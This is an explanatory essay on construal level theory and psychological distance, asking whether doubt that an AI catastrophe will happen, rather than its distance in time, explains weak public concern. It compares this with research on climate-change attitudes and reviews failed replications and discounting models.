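# Doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen, and how to tell whether the public underreacts

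## Psychological distance and the claim about AI

Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. A dentist's appointment tomorrow feels much closer than a stranger's appointment in another city next year. Social psychologists developed the idea to explain how people think about things outside their direct experience, and public opinion researchers later used it to explain why many people seem calm about climate change.

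The same idea may apply to warnings about AI. A number of AI researchers warn of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster of similar scale caused by AI. The public seems to feel some worry but little urgency about this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in its own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. One possible explanation is that people doubt such a catastrophe will ever happen.

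### Four ways for an event to be distant

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the standard account in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). They describe an event's distance from the self in the present moment along four dimensions: time (when it occurs), space (where), social distance (to whom) and hypotheticality (whether it occurs at all).

A recession can vary in all four ways. It may happen next month or in ten years, at home or abroad. It may threaten one's own job or the jobs of strangers. Economists may think it nearly certain or unlikely. Increasing any of these distances should make the recession feel more remote, even if nothing else about it changes.

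The theory's other main idea is construal level, which is how abstractly or concretely a person pictures an event. The theory centrally predicts that people picture distant events abstractly and close ones concretely. Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* illustrates this with a beach vacation. A year ahead, people think of sand and warm sun, which all beach vacations share. Once the plan is a specific trip to Miami in May, they think about what to bring.

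Trope and Liberman expect this because general features are more likely than details to stay the same as distance increases. The aim of contacting a friend will still make sense in a year, but a plan to email her could fail if there is no internet connection. They argue that people think abstractly about distant things out of habit, even when they know the details and abstraction is no longer useful. They also hold that thinking about something abstractly makes it feel further away.

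Probability fits the same pattern, according to Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006), in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely*. They point to the everyday phrase "remote possibility". In one of their experiments, 95 students imagined several plans, among them a camping trip. Some read that the forecast gave a 95% chance of sun, so the trip would almost certainly go ahead; others read that it gave a 95% chance of rain. The students then sorted a tent, matches, marshmallows and some 35 other items into groups. Those with the unlikely plans made fewer and broader groups, a sign of more abstract thinking. (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, have since retested the link for all four dimensions.)

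People who work on AI safety have their own version of the theory, which they call "near" and "far" thinking. The Alignment Forum's *Near/Far Thinking* lists "unlikely hypothetical global events" among the things that go with far thinking, and an AI catastrophe fits that description fairly well for someone who doubts it will happen. If the theory holds, such a person should picture "the end of humanity" with few particular places, machines or days.

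The person will not necessarily worry less, and could worry more. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Change From a Distance*, note that abstract thinking can strengthen self-control and help people act on their core beliefs, which might favour action on a slow and distant threat.

### What "hypothetical" can mean

The hypothetical dimension is the least clearly defined of the four. In *Construing hypotheticals*, Grinfeld, Wakslak and colleagues (2024) apply the word "hypothetical" to imagined, fictional and improbable events. The word could describe at least four different states of mind about AI catastrophe.

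A person may think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and put the chance at, say, 2%. They accept that it could happen and can weigh that chance against the stakes. If the stakes turn out to be larger than they assumed, they have reason to be more concerned.

Someone else may think the event impossible. The campaign group PauseAI describes one way people reach this view. They reason that the world has never ended and everyone who predicted its end has been wrong, so a new warning sounds like one more doomsday cult. A person who reasons this way puts the probability at zero, so raising the stakes doesn't increase the harm they expect.

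A person may also think that nobody can know the probability. Economists and psychologists call this uncertainty about the probability itself "ambiguity". The true figure might be 1% or 40%, and some people treat that as a reason for caution while others carry on as if it were zero. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes something close to the second response among machine-learning researchers. According to the essay, few of them firmly believe that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) will go well or is far off. They have a looser sense that things go well by default and that nothing need change until overwhelming evidence arrives. This is one writer's impression of one profession, but the same attitude could easily exist among the public.

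Finally, an event may be merely hard to picture. This differs from the other three, because a person can be sure that something will happen and still have no image of it. Trope and Liberman also distinguish psychological distance, which concerns when, where, to whom and whether an event will occur, from construal, which concerns what will occur.

An AI takeover can be easy to picture and still seem unreal. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* gave the public familiar pictures of machines out of control, and that these films may also leave audiences thinking that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains. But an event that has not happened can still grip people, provided they can picture it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared several stories about AI harms, and the most compelling one featured an identifiable victim of an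 AI-designed nerve agent. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports.

Researchers often confuse being uncertain with being unlikely. Wakslak and colleagues, for example, write of an event's certainty "(or likelihood)" as though the two were the same. But a coin toss is about as uncertain as an event can be, and heads is not unlikely. A person who is convinced that AI catastrophe will never happen is not uncertain at all, yet on this theory the event should feel as distant to that person as any event could. *Personal and Professional Mitigation Behavioral Intentions of Agricultural Experts*, a climate study, also confuses the two when it defines hypothetical distance as uncertainty about whether a phenomenon occurs and then uses the term to discuss people who reject climate change outright.

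In a stricter usage, "hypothetical distance" refers only to the part of psychological distance that comes from doubt about whether an event will happen. It covers low probability, impossibility and ambiguity. Difficulty in picturing the event falls under construal level.

### The claim in two halves

The claim is that temporal distance (how far off in time people think an event is) dominated public thinking about climate change, but hypothetical distance may dominate public thinking about AI catastrophe. People would then be more inclined to think "not at all" than "not for a long time".

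This is a hypothesis. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) listed how psychological distance affects thinking about the long-term future as one of the questions that still needed research. Later writers have answered parts of this question but have not quite combined them.

The climate half of the claim has an obvious source. *Climate change risk perception in the USA* points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has often framed its discussion around 2050 or 2100, which could make climate change seem like a problem for later. But writers on climate do not usually single out time, as the claim that it *dominated* does. *Cognition in Climate Change*, a 2025 review, says that people often see climate change as distant in time, in space and in social terms together.

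Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to supporting the AI half of the claim. They report that both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, and they argue that accepting the danger feels like a leap of faith to most people because nothing like it has happened before. When they tested messages on 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group. They do not use the term "psychological distance", though, and much of their explanation concerns other causes. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. Any of these could produce a weak response in someone who thinks a catastrophe is quite likely.

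The two threats may also differ because experts are still divided about AI. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate communicator writes that the climate movement spent years building a scientific consensus that reassured policymakers, whereas AI safety advocates are still working on theirs. Until experts agree, whether an AI catastrophe will happen remains an open question for everyone else.

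The hypothesis conflicts with the view that time matters for AI as well. Herd (2024) argues in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* that people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so arguments about the risk should focus on the near term. If Herd is right, someone could fully accept that a catastrophe is coming in 2050 and still care little about it.

The available evidence often cannot decide between these views because distance in time and doubt vary together. The University of Zurich reported a study in which respondents worried much more about present AI risks, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about potential future catastrophes. Present harms are nearer in time than a catastrophe, and there is no need to doubt that they will occur because they already do. Either factor could explain the difference in worry.

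The dimensions may also be linked in people's minds. Trope and Liberman describe research in which people expected to find a rare feline blood type in cats far away and a common one in cats nearby, and they conclude that people expect improbable events to happen in distant places and at distant times. Some theorists explain one dimension by another, and Wakslak and colleagues summarise two such proposals. In the first, a low probability works like a long wait, because a person must play a bad gamble many times before winning. In the second, people care less about future outcomes because they doubt that those outcomes will arrive as promised. If the second proposal is right, even the calm about climate change that seems to come from distance in time might come from doubt.

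### Three senses of "dominate"

The word "dominate" is loose enough that the claim could be true on one reading and false on another.

The claim may mean that hypothetical distance is the dimension on which people feel furthest from the event. Testing this requires comparing years with probabilities, and there is no obvious way to decide whether thirty years is further away than a one-in-ten chance. Wang and colleagues got round the problem by having Australians place climate change on sliding scales from 0 to 100, with the scale for time running from "right now" to "in the very distant future". These ratings can be compared, though 70 on one scale may not feel as distant as 70 on another.

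Or it may mean that hypothetical distance best predicts concern, meaning how worried people say they are or how highly they rank the issue. Prediction depends on differences between people. If nearly everybody found AI catastrophe equally doubtful, doubt could be the greatest psychological distance and still fail to predict concern, because worried and unworried people would not differ on it.

A campaigner or a government would care most about which dimension is dominant in the causal sense, meaning the one whose change would alter concern most. The fact that a dimension predicts concern well is only weak evidence that changing it would alter concern. Wang and colleagues found that people who felt closer to climate change did more about it, but experimental attempts to change how close people felt did not lead them to do more. Perhaps concern also makes a threat feel close.

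Other experiments have had more success. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants used a generative AI to help them imagine a long-term risk as an episode in their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's vignette, this raised psychological closeness by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Attitudes to policy shifted by 0.16 standard deviations where the policy was science funding, and by 0.54 where it was satellite cybersecurity. Closeness alone cannot explain these shifts, because it rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments while the effect on attitudes differed threefold. The figures also don't show which dimension of psychological distance was responsible.

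For AI itself, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median probability that respondents gave for existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The priority they gave the issue also rose, as one would expect if doubt that a catastrophe will happen were holding concern down. But other changes could also explain the rise in priority. Respondents became more confident in their estimates, so ambiguity fell too, and a talk can make a danger seem sooner or more vivid. An audience whose median estimate was already 50% before the event is also hardly representative of the general public.

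### What would count as underreaction

People underreact when their concern or response is lower than the warranted probability and the stakes justify. Response means what people do or support, such as how they vote, which policies they favor, and how much money or time they give. The warranted probability is the chance, or range of chances, that the available evidence supports. Because this definition compares people with the evidence rather than with their own beliefs, people can underreact even when their response fits what they believe.

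Consider two people who aren't worried about AI. Maria thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, but none before 2080. Jon thinks it will never happen. Suppose first that the evidence supports Maria. Then whether she underreacts depends on whether the delay justifies her lack of worry. The answer depends, for instance, on how long the precautions would take to prepare and how much the lives of people in 2080 should count today. Jon's calm follows from his belief, but he underreacts because that belief is wrong, and no argument about the value of future lives would make him worry.

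Now suppose the evidence supports a chance so small that even these stakes call for no special worry. Then Jon is about right. Maria is not underreacting either, although her calm does not fit her own estimate of 10%. A pollster who knew only that both were unworried could not tell which of these situations was the real one.

Some survey questions would make the two even harder to tell apart. *Emotional reactions to climate change*, a comparison of four European countries, measured temporal distance by asking when, if at all, the respondent's country would start to feel the effects. Answers ran from 1 ("we are already feeling the effects") to 6 ("beyond the next 100 years"), with 7 for "never". On an AI version of that scale, Maria would score 5 and Jon 7. Jon would seem to expect a catastrophe slightly later than Maria does, although he doesn't expect one at all.

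If the hypothesis about AI is right, most unworried people are like Jon, and whether they are underreacting depends on how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe could happen. If Herd is right, most are like Maria, and the answer depends on how much delay should matter.

Whether other unworried people are underreacting depends on why they are unworried. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may reasonably worry less than someone who puts it at 50%, and if 2% were correct, some reduction in concern would be justified. Someone who calls the probability unknowable and then ignores the risk is in practice treating the probability as zero, and not knowing the probability doesn't justify that. Someone who cannot picture the event has little reason to worry less because of it, except to the extent that the event is hard to picture because there is no plausible way for it to happen.

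## Does an unlikely event feel distant?

People say that unlikely events feel distant. In 2023 and 2024, Calderon and colleagues retested construal level theory in 78 laboratories, asking participants to rate how close or distant various events felt. Ratings for likely and unlikely events differed by 1.98 standard deviations, about twice the gap between "tomorrow" and "next year". The participants had just read a short explanation of likelihood as a kind of distance, which probably increased the difference.

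The important question for public opinion about AI is whether this feeling of distance has further effects. Improbability could lower concern by making people picture an event abstractly. It could also make the event count for less when people weigh it against other things, or weaken their reaction to other facts about it. For example, someone who doubts that a catastrophe will happen might hardly react to hearing of a shorter timeline.

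### Picturing unlikely events

The camping experiment was one of seven that Wakslak and colleagues ran in 2006. Its effect was modest. Students sorted the items for unlikely plans into 6.2 groups on average and the items for likely plans into 6.9. The other six experiments had between 21 and 52 participants each and tested for abstract thinking in quite different ways.

In one study, 21 students in Tel Aviv watched a silent film of a woman folding papers and drawing shapes on them. They pressed a key whenever one action seemed to end and another to begin. Students with a 95% chance of having to do the same task afterwards marked 49 actions on average, while students with a 5% chance marked 15. In another study, 39 students in New York read a flyer for a research assistant, whose job was to drop a book in front of people and record whether they picked it up. The students later chose between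 two descriptions of this work. Of those with a 5% chance of getting the job, 58% chose the more general description, "conducting helping behavior research", compared with 25% of those with a 95% chance.

Wakslak and colleagues found good evidence that people don't just make less effort with things that probably won't happen. They gave 34 students two kinds of puzzle, both of which involved recognising an object in a broken or noisy picture. The students did better on whichever kind they thought they were unlikely to meet in the main experiment (6.5 correct out of 12 against 5.2 on one of them), and making less effort does not usually improve a score. Another 34 people had to spot a missing detail, such as the band of a man's watch. Seeing the whole picture should get in the way of this task, and those who thought they were unlikely to meet it again did worse, with 17.2 correct out of 30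 against 19.6.

The last experiment used the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that later researchers have relied on heavily. For each of 25 actions, people choose between a description of how it is done and a description of why. Locking a door, for example, is either "turning a key" or "securing a house". Before filling in the form, 26 people unscrambled sentences, a few of which mentioned high odds for one group and low odds for the other. The low-odds group chose 17 "why" descriptions on average, and the high-odds group just under 13.

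Thinking about something abstractly may also make it seem less likely. Wakslak and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Sherman and others in which people imagined catching a disease. Those who imagined concrete symptoms, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than those who imagined vaguer ones, such as a malfunctioning nervous system. barfblog's *Estimating risk* summarises a later study in which people in a concrete frame of mind gave higher estimates of the likelihood of several adverse events, including improbable ones.

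Ease of imagining could explain the disease result just as well as abstraction. Under either explanation, a survey that found vague pictures of AI catastrophe alongside low stated probabilities would not show whether doubt made the pictures vague or vagueness caused the doubt. A vivid story could also raise people's estimates without giving them any new evidence.

### What happened when others looked again

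The link between improbability and abstraction has not held up well. Grinfeld and colleagues, who include three of the four people who wrote the 2006 paper, ran six preregistered studies with 1,605 participants, all using the Behavior Identification Form. Participants preferred "why" descriptions for more hypothetical actions only when the study contrasted them with less hypothetical ones.

This could still matter for AI, because people might picture an AI catastrophe more abstractly when they compare it with, say, a flood, even if they don't when they think about it alone. But comparing events also makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers expect, so the surviving effect is not entirely convincing.

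Calderon and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which each person saw only one version of the scenario. In the part on likelihood, 2,936 people imagined that a friend had asked for help with moving house, but would move only if a job application succeeded. About half read that the chance of success was 95%, and the rest that it was 5%. They then chose descriptions for nine actions, taken from the form, that suited a house move.

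The two groups gave almost identical answers. People who thought the move likely chose an average of 4.53 abstract descriptions, compared with 4.62 among people who thought it unlikely. The estimated effect was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.11. None of the nine actions showed a clear effect by itself. An experiment would need nearly 32,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect this small, and the median experiment in this literature had 70.

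The results for the other kinds of distance were little better. The effect of time was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and the effect of space was 0.04, compared with 0.55. The effect of social distance was the opposite of the predicted one until the researchers adjusted for how flattering the descriptions on the form were. The abstract descriptions sound more flattering, and people like to flatter those who resemble them.

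Defenders of the theory have replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive or were not reading in their native language, that some translations lost the original meaning, and that the manipulations were weak or confusing. They also report a reanalysis and a new replication that both show an effect.

Some of these complaints may be fair, but they do little to support the theory's claim about probability. Calderon and colleagues got much the same result for likelihood after dropping everyone who failed a comprehension check. Laboratories where participants rated the two conditions as further apart did not find larger effects, although the reply disputes those ratings too. Most importantly, the reanalysis and the new replication concern distance in time. Even if the defenders are right that time works roughly as the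 theory says, the evidence for probability is still missing. That would make it harder to explain doubt about AI in the way that others have explained delay in climate change.

A better objection is that Calderon and colleagues used only one measure of abstraction. They did not repeat the sorting, film or picture tasks from the 2006 experiments, so their result doesn't directly contradict those experiments. People might also imagine likely events in more detail than unlikely ones, a difference the form does not measure.

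Still, the wider record gives little reason to trust results from small samples in this field. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports replications of 20 randomly chosen published studies, with samples two and a half times the original size. Nineteen failed. The studies covered the theory in general rather than probability in particular, but the 2006 experiments come from the same literature, and most of them had samples smaller than the median for that literature.

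Abstraction is therefore a poor explanation for public calm about AI, because an effect of 0.03 standard deviations on how people picture an event could hardly produce a large effect on how much they worry about it.

### How much an unlikely outcome counts

A simpler explanation is that people give less weight to things that probably won't happen. Psychologists call this probability discounting, and they usually model it on the way people discount delay. The standard curve for delay is

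V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of an outcome, D is the delay before it arrives, and V is how much it counts for the person now. The constant k sets how steeply that person discounts. Suppose k is 0.05 per year. An outcome twenty years away then counts half as much as an immediate one. It takes another forty years for that weight to halve again, because the curve is steep at first and then flattens.

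For probability, the odds against the outcome take the place of the delay:

V = A / (1 + hΘ), where Θ = (1 − p) / p

If the probability p is 5%, the odds against are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The constant h has the same job as k.

The substitution fits a 1991 proposal by Rachlin, Raineri and Cross that a low probability works like a long wait. A gambler with a 5% chance of winning each round will lose an average of 19 rounds before the first win.

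When h is 1, the formula gives exactly the expected value, which is the outcome multiplied by its probability. This is because 1 + (1 − p)/p equals 1/p, and dividing A by 1/p gives pA. When h is greater than 1, the person gives unlikely outcomes less weight than their expected value, and when h is less than 1, more. Here is how much an outcome of size 100 would count:

| Chance of the outcome | h = 0.5 | h = 1 (expected value) | h = 2 |
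|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.4 | 95 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the 5% row, an h of 2 gives a value of A/(1 + 2 × 19), or A/39, which is about 0.026A. Someone who follows expected value would value the outcome at 0.05A, a twentieth of what it would count for if it were certain. The steeper discounting cuts that roughly in half, so most of the fall in concern comes from the lower probability itself.

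The table also shows why it is hard to tell from someone's worry alone how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% and has an h of 2 should be about as concerned as someone who puts it at 2.6% and has an h of 1, but only the first discounts the risk below its expected value.

### From small bets to disasters

The evidence on h comes largely from choices about modest sums of money with known odds, and even that evidence is inconsistent. In one experiment in *Distance From a Distance* (Maglio, Trope and Liberman, 2013), students chose between an 80% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $200. Both have an expected value of $40, so someone with an h of 1 would be indifferent. Among students who read that the draw would take place nearby, 83% preferred the safer bet, which suggests an h above 1.

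In *Distance from a distance*, Trautmann (2019) offered 174 Dutch students a similar choice, between a 45% chance of €60 and a 15% chance of €180, and about three quarters took the safer option. But in an earlier experiment by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, participants split almost evenly between a 75% chance of €35 and a 15% chance of €175. Trautmann notes that neither result fits prospect theory, a leading account of how people make risky choices. In its usual form, the theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight.

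We can learn very little from such studies about how people discount a disaster. They support the claim that a less likely outcome tends to count for less, but we have no good reason to apply a value of h from a $50 bet to human extinction, which would be an enormous loss rather than a small gain. The students also knew the exact odds, which nobody knows for AI. Wakslak and colleagues cite research in which the weight people gave to a probability depended on how emotional the outcome was, so dread could change h in ways that studies with small prizes would not reveal.

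The reasoning about repeated gambles is also weaker here. A gambler who loses can play again, and a yearly risk repeats in a similar way. At a steady 1% a year, people could expect 99 safe years on average before the disaster. But someone may instead think there is a 5% chance that advanced AI turns out to be uncontrollable and a 95% chance that it was always controllable. In that case, waiting longer does not make the catastrophe any more likely.

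Finally, the formula gives some weight to every probability above zero, so it cannot describe people who dismiss small chances altogether.

### Whether doubt dulls the effect of time

Suppose Anna and Ben learn that an AI catastrophe, if it happens, will come in ten years rather than forty. Anna thinks the chance is 50%, and Ben thinks it is 5%. Both judge by expected value and discount delay with a k of 0.05 per year. For a catastrophe of size 100, Anna's concern should rise from 16.7 to 33.3 and Ben's from 1.7 to 3.3.

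Anna's concern rises ten times as much as Ben's, but both people's concern doubles. Ben's started lower because he thinks the event less likely. Expected value alone would therefore predict that shorter timelines add fewer points of worry among doubters. Doubt would have a psychological effect on sensitivity to time only if Ben's concern rose by a smaller *proportion* than Anna's. Ordinary worry scales are badly suited to checking this, since a 4 on a seven-point scale need not mean twice as much worry as a 2.

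A smaller proportional rise is possible. If people treat low odds as a kind of delay, they might add it to the actual delay, so that V = A/(1 + kD + hΘ). With h = 1 and the same figures as before, the news would raise Anna's concern by 60% but Ben's by only 7%, because the event already feels so far off to Ben that thirty years make hardly any difference.

Maglio and colleagues proposed something like this for all four kinds of distance. They argue that any distance makes people less sensitive to further distance, just as a person can easily tell one pound from two but not 35 pounds from 36. They report nine experiments that support this.

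In the experiment closest to the AI case, 40 participants imagined watching television for two hours. A car company hoped to show the same commercial twice during those two hours, 40 minutes apart, but might not finish editing it in time. Participants rated how long the 40 minutes felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.25 among those who read that the commercial had a 90% chance of being ready, and 3.25 among those who read that it had a 10% chance.

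The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Participants were judging the time between two showings of a commercial, whereas what matters for AI timelines is the wait before an event happens.

An older experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, which Maglio and colleagues describe, is a better test in one respect, because expected value cannot explain its result. People chose between a small sum soon and a larger sum later, and more of them chose to wait when they were unlikely to receive either sum. Lowering both probabilities equally does not change the relative expected value of the two sums. The delay seems to have mattered less to people, although these were again choices about money with known odds.

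Indifference could produce a similar pattern. In another experiment by Maglio and colleagues, 61 people considered a lottery that could win a smaller prize for a close friend or a larger one for a distant acquaintance. Those with a 10% chance of winning were more willing to favour the acquaintance than those with a 90% chance. The 10% group also thought about the choice less carefully and considered it less important. Adjusting for these differences weakened the statistical evidence somewhat but didn't eliminate the effect.

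Trautmann then tried to reproduce several of the group's findings and failed each time. Two attempts tested whether distance makes people less sensitive to probability, and both results leaned the other way. In two more, students in Tilburg estimated the fare for a 2.2 km taxi ride, either in Tilburg or in a city 270 km away. If the effect held, the distant ride would have seemed shorter and so cheaper, but students expected it to cost slightly more. In the last attempt, students judged a two-year term of office to be slightly shorter at a distant university than at their own, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

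Trautmann did not repeat the television experiment, so these failures don't refute the claim that doubt makes differences in time feel smaller. But they make it risky to assume that someone who doubts an AI catastrophe will be unmoved by a shorter timeline for any reason other than expected value.

Doubt might also affect people's guesses about *when* something would happen. In *The where and when of likely and unlikely events* (Wakslak, 2012), students guessed in which of ten rounds a poker player received a very rare hand and in which he received a common one. Their guesses averaged round 5.2 for the rare hand and round 3.5 for the common one, although each hand was equally likely in every round. In another experiment, participants read that few people ever claim on renters' insurance. They put a tenant's chance of needing it at 29% if he was moving in a year later, but at 15% if he was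 moving in the next day. The pattern reversed when participants read that many people claim.

These experiments were also small, with 39 and 52 participants, so their results need the same caution as the others. If the results hold, a person who finds AI catastrophe implausible may give a late date for it mainly because a late date seems to suit an implausible event.

### If probability is not a distance

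Trautmann also questions whether probability can count as a distance. A 10% chance of winning $20 is also a 90% chance of winning nothing, so the same lottery could be distant or close depending on which outcome a person has in mind. Likewise, a 5% chance of AI catastrophe is also a 95% chance of avoiding one.

The objection is weaker for catastrophes than for lotteries. If there is no catastrophe, life goes on as before, so most people who answer a question about AI catastrophe will surely be thinking about the disaster. But the theory has no rule for determining in advance which outcome people will think about. A researcher who finds no effect can always suppose that participants were thinking of the other outcome, which makes the theory very hard to refute.

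Even if probability does not work as a distance in the theory's sense, doubt could still keep people calm about AI. Jon thinks a catastrophe will never happen, so he expects no harm from one, and he can be unconcerned without feeling far away from the event or picturing it abstractly. "Hypothetical distance" would then be just a name for doubt. Researchers could still ask whether concern about AI depends more on how likely people think a catastrophe is or on their timelines, since the two can be compared even if they have nothing psychological in common.

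The analogy with climate change would be weakened more. Construal level theory suggests that doubt and distance in time are two forms of psychological distance, so a message that reduces one might also reduce the other. If they don't share a mechanism, there is little reason to expect a method that makes 2050 feel nearer to work on someone who thinks the event will never happen and needs a reason to believe it could.

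## Which kind of distance mattered for climate change

Time seemed the natural explanation for public calm about climate change because so much of the harm comes late. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, point out that the climate system responds slowly, so many consequences will appear only after several decades. Cutting emissions therefore means paying now for a much later benefit.

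People tend to discount delayed benefits. Most research on this concerned money, but the same tendency seemed to apply to the environment. In *Discounting Future Green*, participants chose between hypothetical outcomes that came immediately or after one or ten years, and they discounted environmental outcomes about as much as financial ones.

None of this shows that delay mattered more than doubt. In *Hyperbolic Discounting with Environmental Outcomes across Time, Space, and Probability*, Sargisson and Schöner (2020) asked 224 psychology students to imagine air pollution that threatened their garden and drinking water. The students' concern fell as the pollution became more delayed, more distant, or less likely. If we fit the simple discounting curve to their median ratings, concern halves at a delay of about six years, a distance of about 70 km, or a chance of about 20%. The curve fits the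 ratings for delay and distance only roughly. Even a perfect fit would not show whether a six-year delay is a bigger obstacle than a one-in-five chance, and Sargisson and Schöner treat the three discount rates as impossible to compare.

Early polls also combined distance in time with other kinds of distance. Brügger and colleagues summarise surveys from 1998 onwards in which people thought climate change was more likely to affect strangers in remote times and places than themselves or anyone they knew. Researchers may also have found less evidence about doubt because fewer of them looked for it. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* (Maiella, La Malva and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 articles on climate behaviour. Twelve covered distance in time and twelve covered distance in space, but only seven covered hypothetical distance.

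### How far away climate change felt

In most surveys, the majority of respondents do not place climate change well into the future, which suggests that time was not the dimension on which they felt furthest from it.

Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, analysed interviews that the polling company Ipsos MORI conducted with 1,822 people across Great Britain. The interviews took place between January and March 2010, during a public row over the emails of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Asked when Britain would start feeling the effects of climate change, 41% said it already was. Very few thought the effects were more than fifty years away or would never come.

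Answers about place and people were more mixed. About 53% thought climate change was likely to affect their local area, and 30% disagreed. About 45% expected a big impact on "people like me", and 46% thought that climate change would mostly affect developing countries. These answers are compatible, since a person can expect serious effects at home and worse ones abroad.

More respondents were unsure about the effects of climate change than about whether it was happening. About a quarter were uncertain that it was really happening, 40% thought people exaggerated its seriousness, and 70% agreed that its effects were uncertain.

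Later research has had similar results. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 84 studies in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*. Where researchers had analysed the dimensions separately, hypothetical distance was generally small, and participants often felt further from climate change in space than in time. Instead of using rating scales, one of these studies asked 46 German and 46 Taiwanese students to write ten statements each about climate change. The statements referred most often to distance in space, followed by time and social distance. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) conclude from opinion polls that most people see climate change as happening now and close by.

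Wang and colleagues came closest to comparing the distances directly, by having Australians rate them on sliding scales. Most participants put climate change at or near zero for both time and doubt, whereas many answers for place and people fell near the middle. Those middle answers are hard to interpret because participants couldn't use the sliders to say that climate change will affect everywhere and everyone. Still, surveys of the general public in which time is clearly the largest distance are hard to find.

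### What went with concern in Britain

A dimension can feel close on average and still separate worried people from unworried ones. Spence and colleagues tested which dimension did this best by using six perceptions of climate change to predict concern. They measured concern with three questions, about climate change in general, its effects on the respondent and its effects on society. They then used the same perceptions to predict whether respondents were prepared to greatly reduce their energy use.

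| Perception of climate change | Concern | Willingness to cut energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain or sceptical about it | −0.350 | −0.178 |
| Unlikely to have a big impact on people like me | −0.300 | −0.189 |
| Unlikely to affect my local area | −0.176 | −0.101 |
| Effects start later | −0.119 | −0.077 |
| Will mostly affect developing countries | 0.025 (not significant) | 0.077 |
| Will mostly affect areas far away | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.000 (not significant) |

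These are standardized coefficients. The top figure means that if two people gave the same answers on the other five perceptions but one was a standard deviation more uncertain, we would expect the more uncertain person to be 0.35 standard deviations less concerned. Together, the six perceptions accounted for 54% of the variation in concern.

Uncertainty was the strongest predictor of concern, and time was the weakest of the four significant predictors. For willingness to cut energy use, "people like me" was a slightly stronger predictor than uncertainty, and time was again weak. Taken at face value, these figures contradict the claim that time dominated. They also suggest that doubt mattered for climate change long before anyone proposed it as the special problem of AI.

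But the uncertainty scale did not measure only doubt about whether climate change was happening. It combined four questions:

- what causes climate change, with answers ranging from natural processes to human activity, plus the option "I think there is no such thing"
- whether the respondent was uncertain that climate change was really happening
- whether "the seriousness of climate change is exaggerated"
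- whether most scientists agree that humans are causing it.

The question about exaggeration is the most troublesome, because someone who calls a problem exaggerated is nearly saying that they aren't very concerned about it. That answer would correlate with low concern almost by definition. The questions about causes and scientists don't strictly measure hypothetical distance either, because a person can be certain that the climate is changing and believe that the sun is responsible. Only the question about whether climate change is really happening directly measures doubt that the event will occur.

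The second-ranked measure has a similar problem, because respondents who expected no "big impact on people like me" would naturally report little concern about effects "on you personally", one of the three concern questions. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that distance and concern may overlap, and that people may answer several of these questions by thinking about how large the impacts will be.

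The comparison also put time at a disadvantage because Spence and colleagues measured it with a single question, and the noise in single questions usually weakens a predictor. The four uncertainty questions together had a reliability of 0.71, where 1 would mean no random error. By the standard formula relating reliability to length, one question of that quality would have a reliability of about 0.38. We don't know how reliable the timing question was, but part of the gap between −0.350 and −0.119 probably comes from comparing four questions with one.

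Spence and colleagues left one further statement out of the scale, that the effects of climate change are uncertain (70% had agreed). Answers to it were only weakly related to answers to the other four questions, so respondents who thought the effects hard to predict were not necessarily the ones who doubted climate change itself. The scale therefore measured something closer to scepticism than to ambiguity, and we can learn little from the British result about people who worry less because they think nobody can know the odds.

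### Doubt inside the questions about time

Another flaw in the timing question is that its seven-point scale put "never" at the far end, as the greatest distance in time. The same flaw would make Jon seem to expect an AI catastrophe slightly later than Maria does.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the correlation. Suppose that 50 people say the effects are already here, 40 say they will come within 25 years, and 10 say never. On the seven-point scale, these answers score 1, 3 and 7. Suppose also that the 10 who say never have a concern of 1 and everyone else has a concern of 3. Among people who expect any effects, timing then makes no difference to concern. Yet the correlation between the time score and concern is −0.85, entirely because of the 10 who say never.

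So few people in the British survey chose "never" that the distortion must have been much smaller. The analysis also adjusted for uncertainty, which should have removed some of the doubt from the time score. But some doubt could easily remain, and if it does, −0.119 overstates the importance of time. Noise in the single question has the opposite effect, so we can't say whether the true figure is higher or lower.

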